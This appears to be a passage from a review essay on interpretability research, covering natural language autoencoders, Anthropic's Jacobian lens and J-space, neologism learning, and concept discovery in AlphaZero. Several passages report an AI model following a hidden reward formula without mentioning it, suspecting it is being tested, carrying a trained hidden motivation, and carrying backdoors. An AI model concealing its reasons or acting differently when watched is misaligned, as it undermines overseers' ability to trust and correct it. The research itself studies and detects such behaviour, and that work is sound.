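### Changing a rabbit into a mouse

Researchers can also test a description by editing it and checking whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude normally ended the second line with "rabbit". The description of its activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit.

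The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They rebuilt a vector from each version, took the difference Δ = ĥ(edited) − ĥ(original), and added it to Claude's activation at the line break:

h′ = h + α |h| Δ / |Δ|

When the strength α was high enough, Claude stopped writing "rabbit", and its most common endings were "mouse" and "house". The edit worked about half the time. Some of the other lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

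This is better evidence than the reconstruction score, because it connects the words of a description to what the model does. But the edit may only have made the word "mouse" more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. A user asked Claude for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Claude usually gave an even number and didn't mention the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered Claude with the difference. Odd answers became much more common, although the edit had not added the word "odd" or any number.

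Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affects Claude's choice but question whether it is a belief about rewards. It might instead represent the task's instructions or a tendency to give a certain kind of answer. Either way, a change that people can describe in one English word altered a state that Claude was using.

### Knowledge that Qwen could not report

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether descriptions can reveal things a model fails to say when asked. They chose three facts about a text that might help a model predict the next word, but that a chat assistant has probably not learned to report. These were the age group of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written (one of three between 1700 and 1920), and the native language of someone writing an essay in English. They removed texts that gave the answer away.

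They then asked Qwen3 8B for each fact in 32 different phrasings, giving it either the text itself or only descriptions of its own activations at four to eight random points in the text. For almost every phrasing, Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions than with the text.

This supports the stronger version of the unspoken-content claim. Short English descriptions conveyed enough of the information about period or accent in Qwen's activations for Qwen itself to use. Someone who saw only Qwen's poor answers might have concluded that it could not put this information into words.

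Claude Opus 4.8, given only the texts, did much better than Qwen did with the descriptions, although it did worse on age than on period or native language. A good enough reader could therefore get the information from the text, and the categories have ordinary names, so Qwen's difficulty came from its own limits rather than those of English.

The experiment does not prove that Qwen had worked out the answers before the verbalizer did. The verbalizer is a copy of Qwen with extra training, and like a probe, it might derive an answer from an activation even if Qwen never did. Its warm start used summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which may have trained it to comment on style and period. Qwen also received several sampled descriptions for each point, which gave it more than one chance to get the right clue.

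Independent evidence supports the descriptions in other cases. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and Russian kept appearing in the descriptions well before the answer began. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the reply.

They also checked the readings that suggested Claude privately suspected it was being tested. Steering Claude towards or away from that suspicion moved the readings in the expected direction. When they made the prompts of eleven tests more realistic, the readings fell or stayed the same in all eleven. Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing only how artificial a prompt looks would behave the same way. Both interpretations are easy to put into words, so the dispute is only about which description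 is right.

### Does the description only restate the prompt?

A verbalizer can do well by guessing roughly what text the model was processing and writing about that text, without reading anything the model has worked out from it. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) calls this text inversion and attributes many of the oracles' apparent successes to it.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested the idea on earlier methods by recovering the input text from a model's activations and having a language model answer questions from that text alone. This usually achieved more than half the performance of reading the activations directly, and matched it on half the tasks.

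Natural language autoencoders have the same problem to some degree. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the text, without a description, and it explained 0.64 of the variance. A full autoencoder whose verbalizer read the activations at 12 consecutive positions explained about 0.8, but its descriptions copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text. The standard version, which reads a single position, copied only 2.8. A large part of a good score may therefore reflect recent wording.

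Text inversion can't explain every result, however. *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) studied three copies of each of four models. Each copy had learned to hint at a different secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it. The researchers gave the copies the same text, which contained none of these words, and used the original model's verbalizer, without retraining it, to describe their activations. The descriptions named the copy's own secret word at 12–25% of positions and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. Since the text was identical, the difference must have come from the activations.

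*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina et al., 2026) tested verbalizers on vectors that no prompt had produced. These vectors combined the activations for several words, such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman", as in earlier word-vector experiments. At the best position, the descriptions named the expected word, such as "queen", 80–87% of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. In cases where the activation for the third word alone never led to the expected word, the combination still did in 77–82% of descriptions. The verbalizers had no actual prompt to restate, though they may have described the most similar familiar text.

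A verbalizer's description can also include information from its own weights rather than from the activation. Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden motivation and asked AI auditors to find it. Auditors who couldn't see the training data that had created the motivation succeeded in 12–15% of attempts with a natural language autoencoder and in less than 3% with other tools. But the autoencoder's verbalizer began as a copy of the same model, so its descriptions of the motivation may have come from its own weights.

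Text inversion is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know what a model has concluded. It does not support the claim that the residual stream holds concepts human language cannot express, because a restated prompt is still text.

### What could the missing 20–40% be?

Much of the missing variance may be ordinary detail that the verbalizer left out. A 500-token description can carry at most about 8,300 bits, while an activation of 4,096 numbers takes up 65,536 bits. The verbalizer can't include everything, and exact names and wording are easy to lose.

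Chalnev independently developed a similar method, described in *Cycle consistent activation oracles* (2026), that limited descriptions to 128 tokens. In one case, the text was about Alice giving apples to Bob, but the description was about Sarah giving away marbles. The descriptions also omitted simple facts that the activations contained. For multiplication problems with two-digit answers, a linear probe read the first digit perfectly, but only 52% of descriptions included it.

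When trained only on English text, the same method answered a yes-or-no question about a text's language with 51% accuracy, no better than guessing. Training on several languages raised its accuracy to 79%, while a probe reached 99.5%. Digits and the names of languages are easy to write, so these losses came from a weak translator.

In their main experiments, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the variance explained rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of training steps doubled. They chose how long to train for each Claude model on practical grounds, so the final values of 0.6–0.8 partly reflect when they stopped. The gains must level off eventually, since variance explained cannot exceed 1, but these experiments do not show where.

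Some of the error may come from the reconstructor, which could produce the wrong vector even from a perfect description. Some may also be variation that makes no difference to the model. Researchers could check this by putting the rebuilt activations back into the model, as Gao and colleagues did with sparse autoencoders.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also raise the possibility that some information is "unverbalizable", meaning the model cannot put it into words. Their example is a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model behave differently. A model may be unable to describe its trigger even when other tools can detect it. But if the trigger is a phrase, a person who found it could write it down, so human language can express it even if the model can't. The part of the internal state that the sentences miss could still hold concepts that human language cannot express, but none of the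 experiments has found any.

Even if we knew every reason a description fails to explain some of an activation's variance, the unexplained share would not tell us what percentage of the meaning is missing. Suppose the first number in an activation is 10 for texts about spiders and −10 for texts about tax law, and the second is 1 if the model represents its input as a likely test and −1 if it does not. If the four combinations are equally common, a description of only the topic explains about 99% of the variance and a description of only the second number explains about 1%, but a safety researcher would learn far more from the second description.

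The recovered share can mislead in the same way. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, reconstruction kept improving with longer training, but after the first 100 steps the descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period and at naming a plausible method for solving a maths problem. The verbalizer had apparently replaced some of this information with details more useful for rebuilding the vector.

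## Which part of its internal state can a model report?

Models seem able to report mainly the concepts that their activations store as directions that each make a certain word more likely. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, these directions account for at most about a tenth of the variance among activations. Researchers can still put into words much of what they have found in the rest, such as verb tense and line length, and the model can often report it too when a question requires it.

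### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's researchers found these directions with a tool they call the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which they describe in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It lists the words that an activation disposes the model to say, either immediately or later. To build it, they calculated how a tiny change to an activation would change the final activation at the same position and at every later one. For each pair of positions, the result is a d × d table of numbers called a Jacobian. They then averaged these tables over many positions in 1,000 prompts:

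J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, with t′ ≥ t

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the final activation at position t′. To read an activation h from layer ℓ, one multiplies it by J_ℓ, rescales the result as the model does before its output, and applies the unembedding matrix W:

token scores = W · norm(J_ℓ h)

The average matters because a table from a single prompt would mix the model's general tendency to say "spider" with how it uses the concept of a spider in that prompt.

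The older logit lens, which showed "spider" only after layer 26 in the Gemma example, leaves out J_ℓ. Suppose d = 2, the rows of W for "spider" and "tax" are (0, 1) and (1, 0), and an activation from a middle layer is (3, 1). Ignoring the rescaling, the logit lens gives "spider" a score of 1 and "tax" a score of 3. If this layer stores the two numbers in the opposite order from the last layer, J_ℓ swaps them to give (1, 3), so "spider" scores 3 and "tax" scores 1.

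The researchers compared the two lenses on six kinds of prompt in which Claude had to work out a known word that it did not write. The J-lens ranked this word higher overall on all six, although its lead was small on two of them. The tuned lens, which learns to predict the model's final output from earlier layers, did worse than both because it tended to show the answer instead of the steps before it.

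### A few words at a time

Each token in the vocabulary has its own J-lens vector at each layer. There are more tokens than dimensions, so weighted sums of these vectors can typically produce any activation. The J-space is therefore not a separate compartment of the residual stream. It consists only of the points that one can reach by adding up a few J-lens vectors with positive weights:

c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c_k v_k, where every c is at least 0 and k is usually no more than 25

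An algorithm chooses the vectors one at a time so that their sum approximates the activation. This sum is the activation's J-space part, and subtracting it from the activation gives the non-J-space part. The method resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that the dictionary comes from the vocabulary and each direction already has a label.

From about 38% to 92% of the way through Claude's layers, around 25 J-lens vectors were typically active at once. They explained at most 10% of the variance beyond what random directions would explain. In earlier layers the readouts were mostly noise, and in the last few they showed the next token.

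Because J-lens vectors overlap, different sets of them can approximate the same activation, and the algorithm sometimes picks tokens that are close to the correct one but wrong. For a calculation whose first step gives 21, it also picked "twent", 26 and 29. A list of active words usefully describes an activation, but the model's concepts need not be divided up in the same way.

### Splitting a concept in two

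To test whether the J-space matters for what Claude reports, the researchers needed concept representations that did not come from the J-lens. For each concept, they recorded the activation just before Claude answered a prompt such as "Tell me about soccer" and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They then split the resulting concept vector into a J-space part, made of 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the variance.

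Next, they asked Claude to think of an item from one of 14 categories, such as sports, and name it in one word. If Claude was about to say "soccer", they might replace soccer with rugby in its activations. They tried this separately with the J-lens vectors for the two words, the J-space parts of the concept vectors, and the rest of the concept vectors, keeping all the changes equally large. They chose replacements that were not among Claude's ten most likely answers.

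| What the researchers swapped | Trials in which the new item reached the top five answers |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Rest of the concept vectors | 5% |

Reaching the top five is easier than becoming the answer, so these percentages overstate how often the report itself changed. The difference is still large, and even the 5% seems to depend on the J-space. Later layers could detect the new concept in the rest of the activation and write it into the J-space. When the researchers prevented this by holding the relevant J-lens coordinates at their original values in every layer, the 5% dropped to zero.

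This result follows partly from the method, because the J-lens selects directions by their effect on the model's output. It would be more surprising if these directions did more than make the model produce their own word immediately. In one test, the researchers told Claude that someone might have inserted a thought into its activations, and added the J-lens vector for "lightning" while it processed this message. Claude named lightning when it identified the thought, but did not use the word earlier in its reply.

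### Steps that Claude does not write down

Swapping "spider" for "ant" is a better test. It changed Claude's answer about the number of legs from 8 to 6. Neither word is the answer, so a later step must have used the new animal. On 50 questions with a similar unspoken step, swapping that step made the matching answer the first choice 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

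Swapping the animals, which were the unspoken step, took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the numbers. If the vector for "spider" simply contained a little of the vector for "8", both swaps should have taken effect in the same layers.

The researchers repeated the split on 90 questions of this kind. Swapping the J-space part of the unspoken step changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials, and swapping the rest did so in 28%. When they again stopped the new concept from entering the J-space, the success rate for swapping the rest fell from 28% to 6%. The rest of the activation therefore contributes more to reasoning than to simple reports, but mostly through the J-space.

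Claude's mental arithmetic seems to use both parts. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers. Replacing "doubled" with "tripled" changed the answer to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. But swapping 4 or 17 for another number had almost no effect, which suggests that Claude did the first addition outside the J-space.

The swaps don't always work. The researchers swapped one country, month, animal or number for another in 16 kinds of question. At normal strength, the swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of the 48 with numbers. Claude may compute with small numbers outside the J-space, or may represent them in directions that the J-lens vectors don't match.

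### What can Claude do without its J-space?

The researchers suppressed the J-space by removing the ten most active J-lens directions at every token across a range of layers. They kept the directions for words that Claude was already likely to say next, to disrupt its reasoning and not just its choice of words. Claude still wrote fluently, and it did about as well as before at judging sentiment and grammar, finding answers in a passage and answering multiple-choice questions. With the strongest suppression, its accuracy on questions that required an unspoken step fell almost to zero. It also did worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at summarizing, translating, completing analogies and writing sonnets.

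Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, is too broad when it lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't need the J-space. Claude's score on trivia questions without multiple-choice options also fell below Haiku's. Claude could apparently still recognise a fact among several options but was worse at producing it without them.

A model can need information in the J-space for one task but not for another. The researchers gave Claude passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When they asked for the language, it answered "French", and when they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and it could still detect a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text. Claude must therefore have had information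 about the language outside the J-space, which it used to continue the passage but not to answer the two questions.

### Is the other 90% beyond language?

The J-lens finds only directions that each correspond to a single token. Anything else in an activation counts as outside the J-space, even if it is easy to describe. For example, the concept of a prompt injection appears in the readouts only as the separate words "prompt" and "injection".

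The researchers examined features from sparse autoencoders to find out what else lies outside. Excluding features that mainly promote the next token, at most about 15% aligned closely with a few J-lens vectors. Among the rest, features for grammar and bookkeeping were the most common. One was active on the loop variable in code that counts down, another on the first digit of a page range in an academic citation, and a third on section headings in academic papers. A short phrase describes each of these features, though few people would think to look for them.

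A model can also store properties with ordinary names outside the J-space. When Claude read past-tense sentences, a probe for tense rose by six standard deviations, even with the probe's J-space part removed, while "past" stayed far down the J-lens's list. The reverse happened when researchers asked Claude to imagine that some JavaScript code was written in Python. "Python" rose in the list, but a similar probe for the programming language barely moved.

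Claude stores line length along a curve and can report it when asked, but apparently only after producing a second version of the information in the J-space. When Claude only had to continue a passage with fixed-width lines, no numbers appeared in the J-lens readouts, and replacing every J-lens number in the forties with one in the sixties did not change where it broke the line. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared at 20 positions in the same passage, and the same replacement changed the answer from "46" to "65". When they asked for the first letter of that number, the replacement changed the answer from "F" to "S".

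In other cases, a model may be unable to report what it does even when asked. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of responses that Anthropic invited, mention earlier research in which a language model's explanation of how it added numbers had little to do with how it reached the result. This supports the stronger version of the unspoken-content claim, but not the inexpressibility claim, because the limitation was in the model's account of itself.

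The 90% figure measures the share of variance, not the share of concepts, so one feature that varies widely can outweigh many others. Some content outside the J-space could be hard to put into words, since sparse autoencoders don't capture everything and researchers can't label every feature. Even the J-lens sometimes gives lists of words that the researchers can't make sense of. They don't know whether these lists reflect noise, concepts that need more than one token, or something they have failed to recognise.

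The researchers suggest that Claude reasons with words, though people can also think in images, because a model that can act only by producing tokens benefits from a format close to tokens. They predict that models that generate images might develop a visual part as well. But a tool that finds only words would miss any existing wordless part. The tests that kept new concepts out of the J-space are evidence against a large wordless part, at least for the questions the researchers used. However, they chose questions whose unspoken steps had one-word names, where a wordless part was least likely to matter.

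### Reading longer phrases

Anthropic's researchers tried two ways to extend the J-lens beyond single tokens. One of them, the template lens, covers about 12,700 common words, including many that take several tokens. For each word, Claude wrote short passages that stopped just before the word would appear. The researchers averaged the activations at the ends of these passages and adjusted the result to emphasise what distinguished that word from the others. In a test where the J-lens showed only "black", the template lens showed "blackmail". When the researchers swapped the template lens's vector for Tchaikovsky with its vector for Beethoven, the nationality Claude gave for the composer of *Swan Lake* changed from Russian to German.

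The oracle lens uses a trained model to propose phrases whose directions together approximate the activation, so it does not need a fixed list. When Claude read some faulty code, the phrases included "delete keys while iterating", which describes the bug. This method explained an average of 31% of the variance in a rescaled version of Haiku 4.5's activations. It can therefore recover more than single words do, but the 31% is not directly comparable with the J-space's 10% because of the rescaling.

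*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) introduces Concept Lens, a method that takes much less preparation. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B was given a sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity can trap light. To answer "event horizon", the model first has to identify the object as a black hole. The J-lens ranked "black", the first token of that phrase, eighth. Concept Lens gives the model the original prompt and first-token clues like this one, and asks it to complete them into phrases. It then puts each phrase into an unrelated text and records the activations that follow. When the phrases were ranked by how well the direction of these activations matched the original activation, "black hole" came first.

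The researchers tested Concept Lens on 2,400 prompts with five open models. When it started from J-lens clues, the right phrase reached the top ten for 36.6% of prompts on average, compared with 21.7% for the template lens. Clues from another token-based tool, the R-lens, raised this to 54.5%. Most failures occurred because Concept Lens never proposed the right phrase. When the researchers added the phrase to the candidates, it reached the top ten for 80–99% of prompts, depending on the model and the lens. The comparison with the template lens is not quite even, because Concept Lens can use the prompt to guess the phrase.

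Gong and colleagues gave a model two versions of a puzzle, one of which contradicted itself, and the model answered "Noor is the youngest" both times. Concept Lens returned "contradiction between the statements" for the contradictory version and "youngest person" for the other. A model can thus register a problem without mentioning it in its answer, and four English words can describe the problem.

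### Replies from outside experts

Anthropic compares the J-space to the "global workspace" in a theory of human consciousness. In this theory, people become aware of information when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems, which makes it available for speech and reasoning. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, call the discovery a landmark but doubt that the resemblance is complete. The brain sustains a thought through loops of activity, while an ordinary transformer passes information through its layers once per token. They also note that 25 concepts is far more than the three or four items people can usually hold in working memory.

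Later tests suggest that 25 active words can represent fewer than 25 ideas. When Claude read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read were active at any point, and only one or two in any single layer. When it read a list of 80 animals, nearly all of the animal words became active after the first few, including those it had not read yet. Together, these words seem to have represented the category "animals".

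Dehaene and Naccache also asked for evidence that concepts enter the J-space in an all-or-nothing way. In response, Anthropic's researchers replaced a country's embedding with a mixture of two countries' embeddings. In early layers the activations reflected the proportions of the mixture, but by the middle layers they were usually close to those for one country or the other. As with the weekdays, there did not seem to be an unnamed concept between the two familiar ones.

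In another invited response, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study possible consciousness in AI systems, accept that some of Claude's representations are especially available for report and reasoning. They are less sure that these representations form a single system. Separate mechanisms might make some reportable because they are useful for arithmetic and others because they are useful for writing. They also point out that the J-lens may miss important concepts, so counts based on it could underestimate how much a model can hold at once. They remain very uncertain whether Claude has any subjective experience.

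Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the internals of language models, replicated the main results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. He is convinced that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate steps, but considers the J-space only an approximation of it. He expects the lens to miss some concepts and to show others that are not there. The order of the steps was also less clear in Qwen than in Claude, because for some prompts swapping the unspoken step worked about as well as swapping the answer.

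His replication also found Chinese characters meaning "what does this mean" that became active when Qwen read ambiguous sentences and seemed to affect how it processed them. The evidence is preliminary, but it suggests that a model can use an existing phrase as a label for a step in its own processing.

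## Do models have concepts for which people have no words?

The best evidence that a machine can have concepts for which people have no words comes from AlphaZero, a chess program that used ideas missing from grandmasters' games. Grandmasters partly learned these ideas by studying examples, so the ideas could be conveyed, at least in part, without names. Researchers have not yet found an equally convincing case in a language model. They have mostly taught language models new words for concepts that people already had.

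### A missing word or an unsayable thought?

The philosopher Jerrold Katz held that any language can express any proposition, meaning anything that can be true or false. On this view, when people can't find the words for a thought, the fault is theirs and not their language's. *Words, Propositions, Reference and Meaning* points out that nobody can prove this principle but a single counterexample would refute it, and maintains that nobody has found one. Katz also argued that people can translate anything said in one language into any other without loss. According to *Philosophy and Translatability*, linguists' counterexamples seriously undermine this second principle as he worded it, though a slightly weaker version may survive.

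Perception is a harder case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content*, Gareth Evans introduced the idea of nonconceptual content to analytic philosophy in 1982. He doubted that people have as many colour concepts as shades they can tell apart. Someone can see that two reds differ without having a name for either. John McDowell replied that someone looking at a shade can express it as "that shade". McDowell later changed the phrase to "coloured thus" after critics objected to its use of the general concept of a shade, as Bermúdez and Cahen (2024) explain in *Notes to Nonconceptual Mental Content*.

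McDowell's reply works only while the sample is in view. Someone who reads "that shade" in a letter learns nothing about the colour. But if a language model has a concept that applies to texts, the samples are themselves text, so a writer can include them. The writer can refer to the concept as "whatever these twenty passages have in common" and then quote the passages, and a reader might learn the concept from them.

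Pruss (2025) shows in *The unthinkable and the ineffable* that it is easy to give a thought a name. Suppose Alice is thinking about exactly one fact. We can stipulate that the sentence "Xyzzies" expresses that fact. Our language then has a sentence for the fact, even if we don't know what the fact is. Pruss notes that this might fail if people could think about a fact only together with others, because we might be unable to say which one we meant. Activations raise a similar problem because many features are usually active at once.

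### The case for new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and machines need new words to understand each other. They picture two overlapping sets, one of human concepts and one of machine concepts. Their example of something outside the human set is move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised experts, and the researchers suspect it came from a general pattern that people have yet to understand. They also expect differences within the overlap. For example, a model's concept of sentiment may not quite match ours, so they would give it a separate label.

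The paper assumes these differences, so it isn't independent evidence for them. Its title is also stronger than its argument. The researchers accept, in reply to the objection that existing words are enough, that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept, if only at length. Without the word "house", people could still describe a house every time they mentioned one, but conversation would be slow, and they could not form words like "houseboat". This is a good reason to coin words, but it doesn't show that any concept is impossible to express.

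### How to teach a model a new word

Their method, neologism learning, adds a token to a model's vocabulary and a row for it to the embedding table. The row can start as a copy of the embedding of an unrelated word, such as "accurate". The researchers write prompts that contain the new word, such as "How do I get promoted? Give me a ___ answer." They pair each prompt with a response that shows the concept and one that doesn't. If the concept is brevity, these might be a short answer and the model's usual long one.

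Training adjusts only the new embedding e, to make this average as small as possible:

average of L(prompt, chosen response, rejected response)

In the simplest version, L is −log p(chosen response | prompt), which does not use the rejected response. The researchers got better results with a loss that also favours the chosen response over the rejected one. All the other weights stay fixed, so the model behaves exactly as before on prompts without the new word.

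In one early experiment, researchers tried to capture one of the model's concepts. They had Gemma score its own answers, then trained a new word on the contrast between the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. When they asked for answers that were "extremely" this word, Gemma scored the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for the opposite. The first request produced an effusive recipe, while the opposite led to a refusal. Gemma's standard for a good answer therefore seems close enough to ours that ordinary words can describe much of it.

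### Can the model define its new words?

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven simple concepts in Gemma 3 4B, using 2,100 examples for each. They then asked Gemma what the words meant. For the word trained on wrong answers, Gemma's output described such answers as "characterized by a complete lack of understanding of the prompt", although no training example had explained the word.

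A plausible definition might still be a guess, so the researchers put the definition into the prompt in place of the word and checked whether Gemma behaved the same way. They measured how much of the gap between its usual behaviour and the training examples this closed:

(result with the word or definition − usual result) / (result in the training examples − usual result)

For the longer definitions, they asked Gemma twelve questions about each word and had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condense the answers into an instruction.

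| Concept | New word | Longer definition | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| **Average** | 92% | 83% | 39% |

On average, the longer definitions worked nearly as well as the trained vectors. Gemini may have had an advantage, because Gemma's answers could show the behaviour as well as describe it. The researchers suspect this happened with "like", where Gemini may have detected how often Gemma used the word. The definition of that concept still worked far less well than the new word. English can express the concept ("use the word 'like' as often as possible"), so the definition failed because the models described it poorly.

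When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of a word trained on single-sentence answers, its list included "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which closes 65% of the gap to single-sentence answers. The same request cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median response from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms. Another example is "unrivaled", which made Gemma's answers more flattering.

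The starting embeddings may explain some of these oddities. The words for flattery and for frequent use of "like" both began as copies of "single", and Gemma's synonyms for them included "unique", "solitary" and "lone". Brevity and flattery are familiar ideas, so a machine-only synonym for either is an unexpected word for a concept people already have, rather than an example of a concept they have no word for.

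Another word in the study came closer to naming a concept of the machine's own. It stood for answers that Gemini scored as more probable than a reference answer. The model produced such answers 28% of the time with five examples in the prompt and 67% of the time with the new word. A short phrase defines this concept, but someone who knew the definition still couldn't easily tell which of two answers fitted it. A new word might similarly let people use a machine's concept before they understand it.

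But researchers chose all these concepts in advance. To find one that only a model has, they would have to start from the model, perhaps from sparse autoencoder features that nobody can label.

### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. It is neither a language model nor a transformer. Its neural network receives a board position and estimates which moves are best and who will win, and a search program uses these estimates to look ahead. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports many strong correspondences between the network's internal representations and human chess concepts.

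Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not have. They started with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves, because such positions probably involved ideas that it learned late in training. For each position, they compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred with several worse ones. They then searched for a vector v, with as few large entries as possible, such that

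v · z⁺_t ≥ v · z⁻_t at every step t

Here z⁺_t is the network's activation after t moves of the preferred sequence, and z⁻_t is the activation at the same point in a worse one. Suppose z⁺ is (3, 1) and z⁻ is (2, 4) at the first step, and they are (5, 0) and (4, 2) at the second. The vector (1, 0) satisfies the inequality at both steps, since 3 is more than 2 and 5 is more than 4. It might represent something AlphaZero's plan was meant to increase. The researchers reversed the inequality to find things a plan was meant to avoid.

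Many vectors found this way would represent familiar ideas or apply to only one position, so Schut and colleagues used two filters. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's example positions. They trained it on some of these positions and tested whether it improved more on the others than it did after training on random positions. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

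The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each remaining vector twice, once from the main directions among activations for AlphaZero's games and once from the main directions for grandmasters' games. They kept the vector only if AlphaZero's games always gave the smaller error, which removed another 27.1%. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters. Passing the second filter shows that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than grandmasters' games, but a human player may still have thought of it.

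Four grandmasters who had each won a world title then tried to learn 13 of the concepts. They solved four puzzles for each concept, studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described any of the concepts to them.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
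| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters improved from 25% to 47%. Their scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12, but it must be at least 0.3 for a total gain of 11 puzzles spread over the concepts in this way, so the result is less certain than the paper reports. The study also had no control group. The grandmasters may just have learned to look for counterintuitive moves, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge, although players at this level do that anyway.

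One puzzle shows what they had to learn. A grandmaster chose to move a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn near the king, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough that White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. Players know each of these ideas separately. In another puzzle for the same concept, a grandmaster called one plan "not natural".

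Schut and colleagues could explain each plan but found it difficult to say what the plans for one concept had in common without oversimplifying. They suggest that a truly new concept may need a new term. This is good evidence for the unnamed-concept claim, at least for AlphaZero, which seems to use patterns that have no established name but that people can begin to learn from examples. It also counts against the inexpressibility claim, because the positions and moves in the lesson can be written in standard chess notation and would fit into a few pages of text.

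These results may not carry over to language models. AlphaZero learned without human examples, whereas language models learn mainly from human writing and so are more likely to share our concepts.

### Patterns in pictures that people cannot see

Image classifiers can use patterns that people don't notice. An adversarial example is a picture altered so slightly that people see no important change, but a classifier gives it a different label. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traces such mistakes to "non-robust features", which are patterns that help predict the right label but that small changes can disrupt.

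In their main experiment, they trained new classifiers only on adversarial examples, using the labels that the alterations had produced. A picture that looked like a dog might be labeled "cat". These classifiers still did well on ordinary pictures, so the alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of cats. As *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) explains, removing non-robust features from the training pictures made classifiers harder to fool but also less accurate.

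*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) agrees with this account that classifiers can learn non-robust features, but argues that some adversarial examples only exploit blind spots in one particular network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) challenges the account more broadly and describes the supposed features as noise-like and meaningless to people. People may sometimes perceive them at least partly, though. In experiments that *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* discusses, people agreed with the machine's labels for two kinds of adversarial examples more often than chance.

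Schut and colleagues define a concept as a useful piece of knowledge that one agent can pass to another. Some non-robust features meet this definition, because a second network can learn them. They are weaker candidates for unnamed human concepts, since people have not learned to recognise them reliably. People seem to be limited here more by their eyesight than by their vocabulary. Bees see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that we can't see, yet we can measure and describe them. A text could likewise specify a pattern of pixels exactly, even if reading it didn't help anyone recognise a cat.

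### A love of cats hidden in numbers

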